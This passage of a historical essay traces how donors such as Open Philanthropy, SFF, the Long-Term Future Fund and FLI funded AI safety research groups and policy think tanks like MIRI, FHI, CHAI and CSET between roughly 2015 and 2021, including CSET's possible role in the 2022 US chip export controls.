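The choice of recommenders affected the outcome at least as much as the formula did. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran three groups of recommenders side by side, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Main track recommended $1,050,000 for the Center for AI Safety, the Freedom track $19,000 and the Fairness track nothing. The Fairness track recommended $326,000 for an AI governance lab at Brown University, and the other two recommended nothing for it. The tracks had different budgets, but that cannot explain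 why some recommended nothing.

Tallinn's budget rose and fell with the cryptocurrency market. In 2020 he made a public commitment covering the years to 2024 (Tallinn, 2020, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*). The commitment for 2021 was 20,000 times the lowest price of ether that year, $718.11, or $14.4 million. He gave $22 million that year (Tallinn, 2022, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*), and warned that the S-process alone could not handle the sums he would owe if the price held up. Like Open Philanthropy, he could end up with more money than he had ways to allocate.

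### Small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a way for effective altruists to pool their donations and let someone better informed spend them. The fund had little money at first. When Critch asked for $50,000 to start BERI, it granted him all it had, which was $14,838 (Long-Term Future Fund, *March 2017*, 2017), and its manager found the rest elsewhere.

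By 2019 a committee ran the Long-Term Future Fund. In the spring round, members voted independently, then discussed the applications until they reached a consensus. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications had closed, so the committee reopened them for two weeks. It gave $875,150 to 21 recipients, an average of about $42,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). The next round gave $415,697 to 13 recipients, an average of about $32,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, *August 2019*, 2019). The member who most favored a grant usually wrote its public explanation, so donors could read the reasoning behind quite small grants at a time when Open Philanthropy was explaining fewer of its large ones.

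McAleese calculated that the fund's median grant for AI safety was about $25,000, compared with $100,000 at SFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. These figures include grants made after 2021, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A grant of $25,000 might let one person leave a job for several months to learn machine learning or finish a piece of research. Open Philanthropy was short of staff, and investigating ten such people would have taken far more staff time than investigating one organisation that wanted $250,000. In 2019 SFF could give only to charities, so it could not easily fund these people either.

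Small grants also limited the loss when a project failed. If half of the 13 people in a round like August 2019's had produced nothing, the loss would have been about $200,000, less than a typical Open Philanthropy grant. The fund could therefore support people with no track record, but it could not keep a research group going for years.

### A university grant, public appeals and a windfall

The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that supports academic research in many subjects, gave the University of Cambridge £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016. The grant ran for ten years, far longer than the two or three that Open Philanthropy usually promised. The centre studied the effects of AI in general, and an estimated quarter of its people worked on very advanced AI, which suggests that much of the £10 million paid for work other than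 AI safety. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the trust also helped to fund CHAI at its launch, alongside FLI and Open Philanthropy, which contributed $5.5 million.

MIRI raised some of its money from its readers through public fundraisers, usually held at the end of the year. The one in late 2017 raised about $2.5 million, more than MIRI's whole budget for 2016, from more than 300 donors, including $100,000 from BERI. These donors could support MIRI's unusual mathematics, which most academics ignored, without a panel agreeing that it was worthwhile. Most of them already read MIRI's blog or belonged to the same social circles.

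The largest single gift of the period came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave FLI a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that had arrived in his digital wallet during a craze for such coins. He expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for it. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026) reports that FLI sold the coins for roughly $500 million. But BitcoinEthereumNews' *Vitalik Buterin Explains $500M SHIB Gift, Pushes Back on AI Regulation Campaigns* gives $500 million as the total for FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India, so FLI's share is uncertain.

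Even half of that sum would be more than the roughly $216 million that Open Philanthropy awarded for AI risk from 2015 to 2021. Nobody had reviewed a proposal for the gift or considered whether FLI was the right body to spend it, and Buterin had thought he was giving a small fraction of the amount. He objected to FLI's campaigns for AI regulation only after the money already belonged to FLI. The gift came too late to sustain much work during the quiet years, but it meant FLI had a great deal of its own money when attention to AI risk returned.

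### How far these donors were independent

The smaller donors paid for work that Open Philanthropy avoided or could not reach. The Long-Term Future Fund supported individuals, and FLI supported academics with speculative ideas. Open Philanthropy's staff thought they probably would not have funded six policy and strategy projects in FLI's 2015 round. Tallinn's grants were almost all general support, and some went to causes that a more cautious donor might have found embarrassing. He gave $103,000 to the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on cryonics, a field that Muehlhauser had studied as a cautionary example.

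FLI also sought the publicity that Open Philanthropy mostly avoided. Its 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, about autonomous weapons in the form of tiny drones that hunt people down, had an estimated 70 million views by the end of 2018. Open Philanthropy did support some of FLI's public work, giving it $176,000 after 2019 to produce educational materials about the risks of advanced AI.

Tallinn, Musk, Buterin and the Leverhulme Trust were financially independent of Open Philanthropy. Their wealth came from different sources, so a fall in Facebook's share price would not have hurt them all. Cryptocurrency carried its own risk, as grantees of the FTX Future Fund learned when the exchange behind it went bankrupt in 2022.

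The Long-Term Future Fund was much less independent. Its first manager, Nick Beckstead, also worked at Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 40 per cent of the fund's income in 2022. Tallinn was another large supporter, giving it $675,000 and $1,417,000 in the two S-process rounds of 2021. An applicant turned down by Open Philanthropy could still get money from the fund, but the fund would have shrunk if Open Philanthropy had stopped giving.

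The donors' advisers had even more in common than their money did. They had read the same authors and often worked at organisations that the others funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $9.6 million in recommended grants for the second round of that year. Half of it went through charities with "effective altruism" in their names, some of which were only handling the money for other groups. The S-process could fund a project with only one enthusiastic supporter, but that supporter had to belong to this small community.

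## Research groups that lived on grants

Four research groups depended heavily on these donors. MIRI and FHI had existed for years before they received large grants, while CHAI was founded with a large grant. AI Impacts, which studies when powerful AI might arrive and what it might do, was so small that MIRI spent more in a month of 2020 than AI Impacts spent in two years.

The table lists the main awards by the year the donor made them. Open Philanthropy made each award unless the table names another donor.

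| Year | MIRI | FHI | CHAI | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | $1.8m from FLI | | |
| 2016 | $500,000; $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, a private donor | | about $5.5m | $32,000 |
| 2017 | $3.75m over three years; about $2.5m from a public fundraiser | £1.6m | | |
| 2018 | $150,000 for retraining programmers | £13.3m | | $100,000 over two years |
| 2019 | $2.65m over two years | | | |
| 2020 | $7.7m over two years; $903,000 from SFF | university freezes fundraising | | $50,000 |
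| 2021 | $15.6m from an anonymous investor; $4.4m from Vitalik Buterin | | $12.0m over five years | $303,000 through SFF |

### MIRI and its sceptical donor

In 2016 MIRI worked mainly on what it called agent foundations, the question of how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think and act. One problem was how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet checked. The quadrillionth digit of pi is fixed, for example, but a machine that has not calculated it should give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance. Ordinary probability theory does not help, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

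Logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, treats the probabilities as prices in a market for bets on those statements. The prices are acceptable if no trader whose strategy a computer can work out reasonably fast could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. MIRI found a procedure that passes this test, but it is far too slow for practical use.

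Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research so hard to judge that it set up a special review before making it a first grant. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for the review. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student divided the papers among themselves, and Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme as a whole.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that its research programme could do little to reduce the risk compared with other research the funder might support. It thought a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce as much in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which is how AI has developed since.

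MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been right, but if so, no review of a practical length could have counted against MIRI.

Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could justify granting MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000. One reason to give was that they were unsure of their assessment, because few people were qualified to make one. Another was that MIRI had been writing in depth since 2001 about how to give a machine the goals people intend, when almost nobody else was. Part of the money paid for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy's staff also thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

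In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would probably stop renewing its grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. It renewed the grant after about a year, at two and a half times the annual rate. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, this was largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The staff were still sceptical of the research, given the balance of their advisers' opinions.

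After that, Open Philanthropy published less of its reasoning. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) refers readers to the earlier pages for the pros and cons, and explains that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy explained its $7.7 million grant in 2020 the same way. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and part of an earlier one came to $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60 per cent of its expected budgets. Support had grown almost ninefold in four years, while the donor's stated doubts had hardly changed. Hits-based giving can justify backing research that the donor doubts, but it does not explain why the sum rose so much.

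### A failed programme and a second career

By 2020, outsiders could not examine MIRI's main work, which it kept secret by default. In 2017 it had begun looking for a way to build capable AI without gradient descent, the standard method, which gradually adjusts millions of numbers in a program to improve its answers. People can rarely tell how the resulting program works, and MIRI wanted a design that they could understand from the start.

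In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, he was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

The failure did not cause a financial crisis. Five months later, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI tokens that it sold for $15.6 million, and Buterin gave ether worth $4.4 million. The investor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of the gift a year from 2021 to 2024 and the remainder from 2025, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). These limits kept MIRI from spending the gains of one good year for cryptocurrency on a brief hiring spree. MIRI (2024)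 said it had not needed a fundraiser since 2019 because of the gifts of 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research ambitions.

General support funded MIRI while it reconsidered its strategy for a couple of years and then changed its purpose, whereas a grant tied to the 2017 programme would have ended when that programme did. Around 2022 MIRI moved from technical research to warning the public and working out how governments could halt the race to build superintelligence. In 2025 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI (2025) put its spending that year at about $7.1 million and had roughly seven people working on communications.

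Open Philanthropy avoided alarming the public throughout the trough, but it helped to preserve MIRI, which later did alarm the public. Dustin Moskovitz evidently did not object, since he gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026. MIRI's ordinary supporters had also stayed. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 155 of about 350 donors had given before, and that they supplied 62 per cent of the $1.8 million raised before matching funds.

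The research has lasted less well. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called agent foundations a clear success whose ideas had become basic to how people in the field discuss agency. The same employee thought that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The success they described was influence on discussion, and no leading company is known to build or test its systems with logical induction.

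MIRI probably influenced modern AI more through its staff than through its research. Evan Hubinger, who spent 2020 comparing proposals for making deep learning systems safe, later joined Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, also on MIRI's staff, co-founded Redwood Research in 2021.

### FHI and the money it could not spend

In its first decade, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had too little money, with too many conditions attached. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), an account by a long-serving member, 60 per cent of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from an Oxford school endowed by the entrepreneur James Martin, and the insurer Amlin and private donors supplied 20 per cent each. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Nick Bostrom, and they took on less relevant projects to bring in money. For Amlin, FHI studied whether insurers'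 reliance on the same imperfect catastrophe models could endanger the whole industry.

FHI's funding grew after the success of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The institute received grants from FLI, €2 million from the European Research Council and then two awards from Open Philanthropy. The second award, of £13.3 million, was at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Staff could now start their own teams, whose subjects included AI, pandemics and the ethics of future populations. FHI reached about 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic.

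Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. FHI belonged to the philosophy faculty, which had little administrative capacity for hiring, and from 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. FHI could not easily replace staff who left, and by June 2022 it had as many people as in 2017. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the institute closed.

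FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy. They counted 308 emails they had to read or write before they could start using one small grant, after both the donor and the university had approved it. During the first wave of Covid-19, donors offered to fund a worldwide expansion of a forecasting project led by an FHI researcher. The expansion never happened because the university could have accepted the grant only with great difficulty, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers.

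The university had its own complaints, which Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gathers from people on several sides. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, thought it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and wrote in his letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

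A real disagreement lay behind these grievances, though they look petty beside a £13.3 million grant. The faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI valued ideas that might change the world, whatever form they took. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty was not simply hostile to this kind of work, since it got on well enough with the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional group, for that institute to outlast FHI.

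The sources lean towards FHI's side. Sandberg was one of its researchers, Ough's magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy, the faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university issued only a short general statement. Bostrom said the official reason for the closure was a lack of capacity to manage the institute. He also asked whether the closure had anything to do with a racist email he wrote in 1996, and was told that it did not. The university had suspended him over the email in 2023 before accepting his apology as sincere.

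At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy pressed Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but this did not solve FHI's problems, and its staff told Ough that the approach was badly received. The staff discussed moving to a college or the physics faculty, or leaving Oxford, but they valued the university's name. The AI governance team left in 2021 and survived as an independent organisation. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, Sandberg's report concluded that FHI might have needed to put more effort into university politics.

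Owain Evans and two younger researchers at FHI helped create a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, and major developers still use it. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike helped develop the now-standard method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. FHI deserves only part of the credit for that method, since Leike did much of the work at companies.

### CHAI inside a computer science department

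CHAI fit more easily into its host university because Russell's students could publish at the usual computer science conferences. The centre studied machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to learn it from how people behave.

Rohin Shah, a student there, worked with colleagues on what a robot can learn about people's preferences before it acts. If a vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, people must have been walking around it, so the robot can infer that they do not want it broken. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a machine whose instructions cover only some of what people value. In their model, the machine keeps moving resources away from everything else. If its instructions covered homes and jobs but not parks, it would eventually build over the parks.

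The 2016 grant lasted until 2021, when Open Philanthropy renewed it for five more years. The renewal now totals $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) gives its purpose as expanding research and student training. CHAI had been spending less than $2.4 million a year. It spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept spending below plan, and had about $11 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2021.

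CHAI's funding lasted five years, about the length of an American doctorate, so it could take on students without worrying that the money would run out. Shah went on to DeepMind's safety team, and Hadfield-Menell became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. CHAI's papers covered a wide range of topics, and some had little to do with catastrophe because the group worked in an ordinary academic department. Learning from human preferences has since become standard in industry, though mostly through work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Companies have not built their main products around Russell's stricter idea of a machine that remains unsure of its goal.

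### AI Impacts and its surveys

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014, and MIRI handled its money. Open Philanthropy gave it $32,000 in December 2016 and, by Open Philanthropy's own record, $100,000 over two years in 2018. It gave another $50,000 in November 2020, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* (2020). These grants total $182,000, less than Farquhar's estimate of the annual cost of one company researcher. AI Impacts had one or two staff for most of 2021 and ended the year with enough money for about six months.

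AI Impacts is best known for its survey of AI researchers about when machines will outperform people and how that might turn out. Grace first ran it in 2016 with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and elsewhere, and FHI's closing statement lists the resulting paper among its own key papers. Open Philanthropy's early grants came after this survey, but they helped sustain a group that could repeat it. Open Philanthropy later gave $345,000 specifically for an expert survey, as well as larger sums for general support.

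Repeating the questions made the answers more useful by showing how forecasts changed. In the 2016 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2022 survey appeared just before ChatGPT, and the following spring people who warned about AI quoted its finding that the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about one in six of the invited researchers had replied, so the figure may not represent the profession, but hardly anyone else had asked the question, and the surveys cost very little.

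### Professors and new laboratories

Open Philanthropy also funded established professors. In 2017 it gave about $2.4 million over four years to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, and its partners at McGill University, and about $1.3 million over four years to Percy Liang's group at Stanford. The grants were meant to make safety a respectable subject for good students, since the professors already had plenty of other work in AI. Bengio became one of the most prominent people warning of AI catastrophe in 2023, but he has attributed his change of mind to ChatGPT, so the grant probably had little to do with it.

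The nonprofit Ought tested factored cognition, in which people answer a hard question by dividing it into pieces so small that each helper can work without seeing the rest. To check a long report, for example, one person might verify a single sum and another a single quotation. If this works, people might be able to check an AI system's answers even when nobody could judge the whole. Open Philanthropy gave Ought $1,593,333 in 2020, according to Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020), and set the amount by the same committee method it had used for MIRI.

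Ought mostly stopped these experiments with small pieces of a question and moved to Elicit, an assistant that uses language models to help people search and summarise research. Elicit gained users, and *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?*, a directory of the field, describes it as a separate organisation that Ought incubated.

Redwood Research received about $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, its first year of public research. It began by trying to make a language model continue stories without ever describing an injury. Redwood chose that subject for convenience and wanted to learn whether developers could make any rule almost unbreakable. It made the model harder to trick, but people could still trick it, and the group later moved on. From 2023 it became known for AI control, the study of safeguards meant to hold even if an AI system tries to get around them.

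### What several years of money could do

These groups depended on long grants to different degrees. MIRI expected to raise $1.6 million to $2 million in 2016 without Open Philanthropy, so it would probably have survived, at perhaps a third of its later size. FHI had lasted a decade on other money, though it spent part of that time working on insurance. Without long grants, CHAI and Redwood probably would not have started when they did. The grants mostly let MIRI and FHI grow and choose their own subjects, and the people at the centre of both would very likely have carried on without that money.

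The grants did more to keep researchers in the field than to keep them at any one organisation. Many of those who left MIRI after its programme failed, or FHI after its freeze, found similar work elsewhere because the same few donors were funding new organisations. A researcher leaving MIRI in 2014 would have had few such options.

General support, however generous, did not help a group choose what to work on. MIRI had secure funding and talented staff, but its largest project still came to little. Secure funding also had a drawback, because a group with five years of reserves can go a long time before it has to justify its work to anyone outside. AI Impacts, with six months of reserves, could not plan its next survey until somebody paid for it.

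Grants also could not make a university a willing host. Open Philanthropy could cover every salary at FHI, but Oxford signed the contracts and controlled the accounts. Russell's position at Berkeley gave CHAI protection that FHI never had. Independent nonprofits such as MIRI avoided the problem by having no host, but they gave up the prestige and supply of students that come with a university. FHI's staff wanted those benefits enough to stay at Oxford until it was too late to leave.

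## Policy organisations built before there was demand for them

Between 2016 and 2021 no government was asking how to prevent an AI catastrophe, so donors who wanted good policy advice to exist had to fund it years before anyone might use it. Most of their money went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that found an audience by working on questions officials were already asking, above all about China.

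### The case for paying early

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) gives the donor's reasons for the grant. Staff expected people to demand government action more often if AI kept advancing quickly. They thought the effects of a big funding programme or a new regulation would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019, so it would matter a great deal whether officials had good advisers when they had to act. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, had found a precedent in the early growth of bioethics.

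The staff also agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, whose report *Technology Roulette* argued that people in national security care too much about having better technology than their rivals. Better technology does not prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which come from the behaviour of a whole system and cannot be found by examining its parts. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an emergent consequence of countries adapting to new technology. With AI, the staff had in mind arms races, or a country striking first because it feared losing its weapons. They thought the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse.

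Hardly anyone in government wanted to hear about AI catastrophe. Muehlhauser thought this was understandable, because the danger was speculative, lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon, and might be impossible to do much about until later. A think tank that wrote only about this danger would have had few readers in 2019.

### CSET's founder, staff and subjects

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Georgetown announced the centre under the title *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Open Philanthropy said the grant was unusually large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started.

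Jason Matheny, the founder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation in private conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policy. He also shared much of the donor's outlook, having worked in global health and on finding cost-effective ways to do good. Few people could have been credible to both the security establishment and the donor. Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged that the case for the grant depended heavily on him and wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if he left.

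Matheny hired people who would have suited any security think tank. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology in the CIA's unit for openly available information. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest appeals court. Helen Toner was the clearest link to the AI safety community. She had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, then lived in Beijing studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

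CSET studied other countries' progress in important technologies, wrote briefings with practical options for officials, and trained people for policy jobs. Dewey Murdick, who had worked on data analysis at the Department of Homeland Security, ran a data science team that could give numerical answers to questions such as who was patenting what in robotics. CSET also published English translations of Chinese policy documents, which were useful to officials who couldn't read Chinese, regardless of their views on superintelligence.

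Open Philanthropy's money was not tied to short-term projects, so CSET did not have to sell its work to government agencies one project at a time, as a more conventional think tank might have done with some of it. Murdick told the student newspaper The Hoya that the first grant was "basically a risk" and that it gave researchers time to find the problems that mattered most to people in Washington (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). By his account, CSET mostly used this freedom to serve its audience better, though it could have used it to study unpopular subjects.

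By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. It listed the White House, the National Security Commission on AI and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee among those that had cited its research. The list is CSET's own, and Matheny sat on the commission, but the range of readers is still impressive for a centre less than three years old.

Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million that January, and in August, with Murdick now in charge, it recommended a further $38,920,000 over three years. Together with its earlier grant, these come to about $102 million. CSET never found another donor able to replace Open Philanthropy. The only other sizeable donor was the Hewlett Foundation, which by CSET's account raised its support for a project on AI and cybersecurity to a total of $5 million over five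 years.

### From the think tank to the White House

Several of CSET's senior people joined the Biden administration in 2021. Matheny took posts at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Tarun Chhabra became the council's senior director for technology and national security. Saif Khan, who had written several of CSET's papers on computer chips, also joined the council.

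Matheny also brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he did so under a law that lets the government borrow experts from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. The arrangement later drew complaints about donors' influence in Washington.

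CSET deserves only part of the credit for these careers. Chhabra had already worked at the National Security Council, written speeches for a defence secretary and run a project at the Brookings Institution, and Matheny had been a senior intelligence official. Both could well have joined a Democratic administration without CSET. But CSET gave them a couple of years to work full-time on AI and chips, with colleagues doing the same, just before they had the chance to act.

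### Did CSET cause the chip export controls?

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) explains that the new rules required sellers to have a licence that was hard to get. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of these chips, so the rules were probably the most important thing any government did about AI that year.

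The left-wing magazine Jacobin gave CSET much of the responsibility for the chip export controls, writing in *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) that they "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. There is evidence of some influence. Matheny urged Congress in September 2020 to agree with allies on controls for chipmaking equipment, and in January 2021 *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) set out the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips. People from CSET then held the relevant jobs. Aspen Security Forum's short biography *Tarun Chhabra* credits him with leading the development of export control policy, and the Washington Examiner quoted the news site Semafor calling Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions.

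CSET's research also contributed to the case for a wider chip ban. CSET reported that the Chinese military relied on American technology, and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, for its AI chips. Sheehan wrote in a Carnegie Endowment article that revelations of this kind, about the military buying chips through middlemen and shell companies despite a long-standing ban, strengthened that case.

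The timing is also suggestive, because the rules came a month before ChatGPT, when few people outside the AI companies were convinced that systems would keep improving with more data and computing power. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby called this "quite some foresight". An official who had spent two years at CSET was much more likely to have that foresight than one who had not.

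Still, "carefully directed" is far too strong. American chip policy had been tightening since before CSET existed. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, dates the decisive shock for China's leaders to April 2018, when the United States put extremely strict controls on the telecommunications company ZTE. The wider security community was already arguing about a ban, and some analysts opposed one because it might push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, named Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, as an architect of the rules, and Sullivan had not come from CSET. Matheny left the White House in June, four months before the announcement.

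The rules also differed from what CSET's early papers had emphasised. Khan and a co-author, Carrick Flynn, had written about keeping China dependent on democracies for its chips, and China stays dependent only while it can still buy them. The administration restricted chipmaking equipment, which fits that idea, but it also cut off the best chips altogether, which fits it much less well.

Most likely, a harder line on chips was coming anyway, and people from CSET made it come sooner and target AI more precisely. That would be a lot of influence for a three-year-old think tank. Nobody has shown how much they sped it up, and the officials who would know have reasons to claim too much credit or too little.

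### GovAI, the cheaper version

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied peace between great powers and the role of honour in causing wars, started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016. Open Philanthropy's list of governance grants shows no grant to Dafoe before 2017, so the members were presumably at first either unpaid or on their ordinary university pay. The group moved to Oxford and in 2018 became GovAI, a centre within FHI.

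GovAI could study catastrophe more directly than CSET because it had less need to please officials. It mostly did basic research on which questions mattered, who might regulate AI companies and by what right, and how rival developers or states might cooperate. It began giving more concrete advice only around 2020, as governments became interested in rules for AI.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. The university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his university post. The staff decided to form an independent nonprofit, which would also spare them much administration, and most of GovAI's members already worked elsewhere. At first Dafoe was to stay on as co-leader. A reader of the announcement pointed out that GovAI studied the regulation of AI companies and would now be co-led by an employee of one. GovAI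 replied that people would recuse themselves from decisions where they had a clear conflict of interest, and that it took no money from companies. Ben Garfinkel became director.

EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists GovAI's funding up to July 2022 as nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from SFF and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. This excludes earlier grants to Yale and FHI for Dafoe's work, but even so CSET received more than twenty times as much. By 2026 GovAI had offices in Washington and London, and former members in the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the largest AI companies. Per dollar, it may have done at least as well as CSET at placing people where decisions are made, though hardly any of them were there before 2022.

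### Other think tanks, and Cambridge

Muehlhauser's 2020 list includes 22 grants that he classed as almost entirely for AI governance, 14 of them from 2020, so most of this network was only a couple of years old when attention returned.

Several grants paid for small projects at established institutions. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security Risks from Militarized AI* records $101,187 over 18 months for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for ways to make countries less likely to blunder into war over military AI. The Wilson Center ran seminars on AI for congressional and executive branch staff and some members of Congress. Open Philanthropy also paid the RAND researcher Andrew Lohn and the consultancy WestExec for work on how to gain real confidence that an AI system is safe to use. These grants came closer to the original worry than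 most of what CSET published, and they also addressed a familiar military concern, that weapons might fail unpredictably.

No Cambridge centre appears on the list. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence got their money from other sources and did not need to be useful to the Pentagon. Even without that pressure, catastrophe was only part of the Leverhulme centre's work.

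### Preparation, or money for great-power competition?

Open Philanthropy accepted in 2020 that much of the governance work it funded would concern "more immediate, tractable issues", and that some grantees would have no interest in transformative AI. It asked only for a decent chance that the work would improve how transformative AI turned out. On this view, CSET's chip reports were a way to earn trust. An official who has relied on a think tank's figures about Chinese factories for years will probably listen when it raises less familiar concerns. Some of CSET's work also addressed the dangers Open Philanthropy cared about. Imbrie and Kania wrote in 2019 about ways for great powers to cooperate on AI safety, and CSET published work by Wyatt Hoffman on how machine learning in cyber defence could make clashes between states more aggressive.

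Critics saw the same record as evidence of a hawkish agenda. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that longtermists, who believe the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now, had for years quietly pressed the White House towards a more aggressive policy. Open Philanthropy had justified the grant by warning that officials were too attached to technological superiority, yet the best-known policy that CSET's people worked on aimed to preserve America's superiority.

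CSET's three grants equal nearly half of the roughly $216 million that Open Philanthropy awarded for AI risk between 2015 and 2021. That total therefore includes funding for a great deal of analysis of Chinese industry, and it overstates spending on AI safety in the narrow sense.

Defenders can reply that the controls also served safety, because if fewer countries can build the most powerful systems, the leaders may feel less hurried and take more care. But the controls could just as well convince China that it must catch up at any cost, and make it less willing to discuss shared dangers. Muehlhauser was wary of pushing for particular laws because he was unsure whether they would do good or harm, and that uncertainty applies at least as strongly to a trade war over chips.

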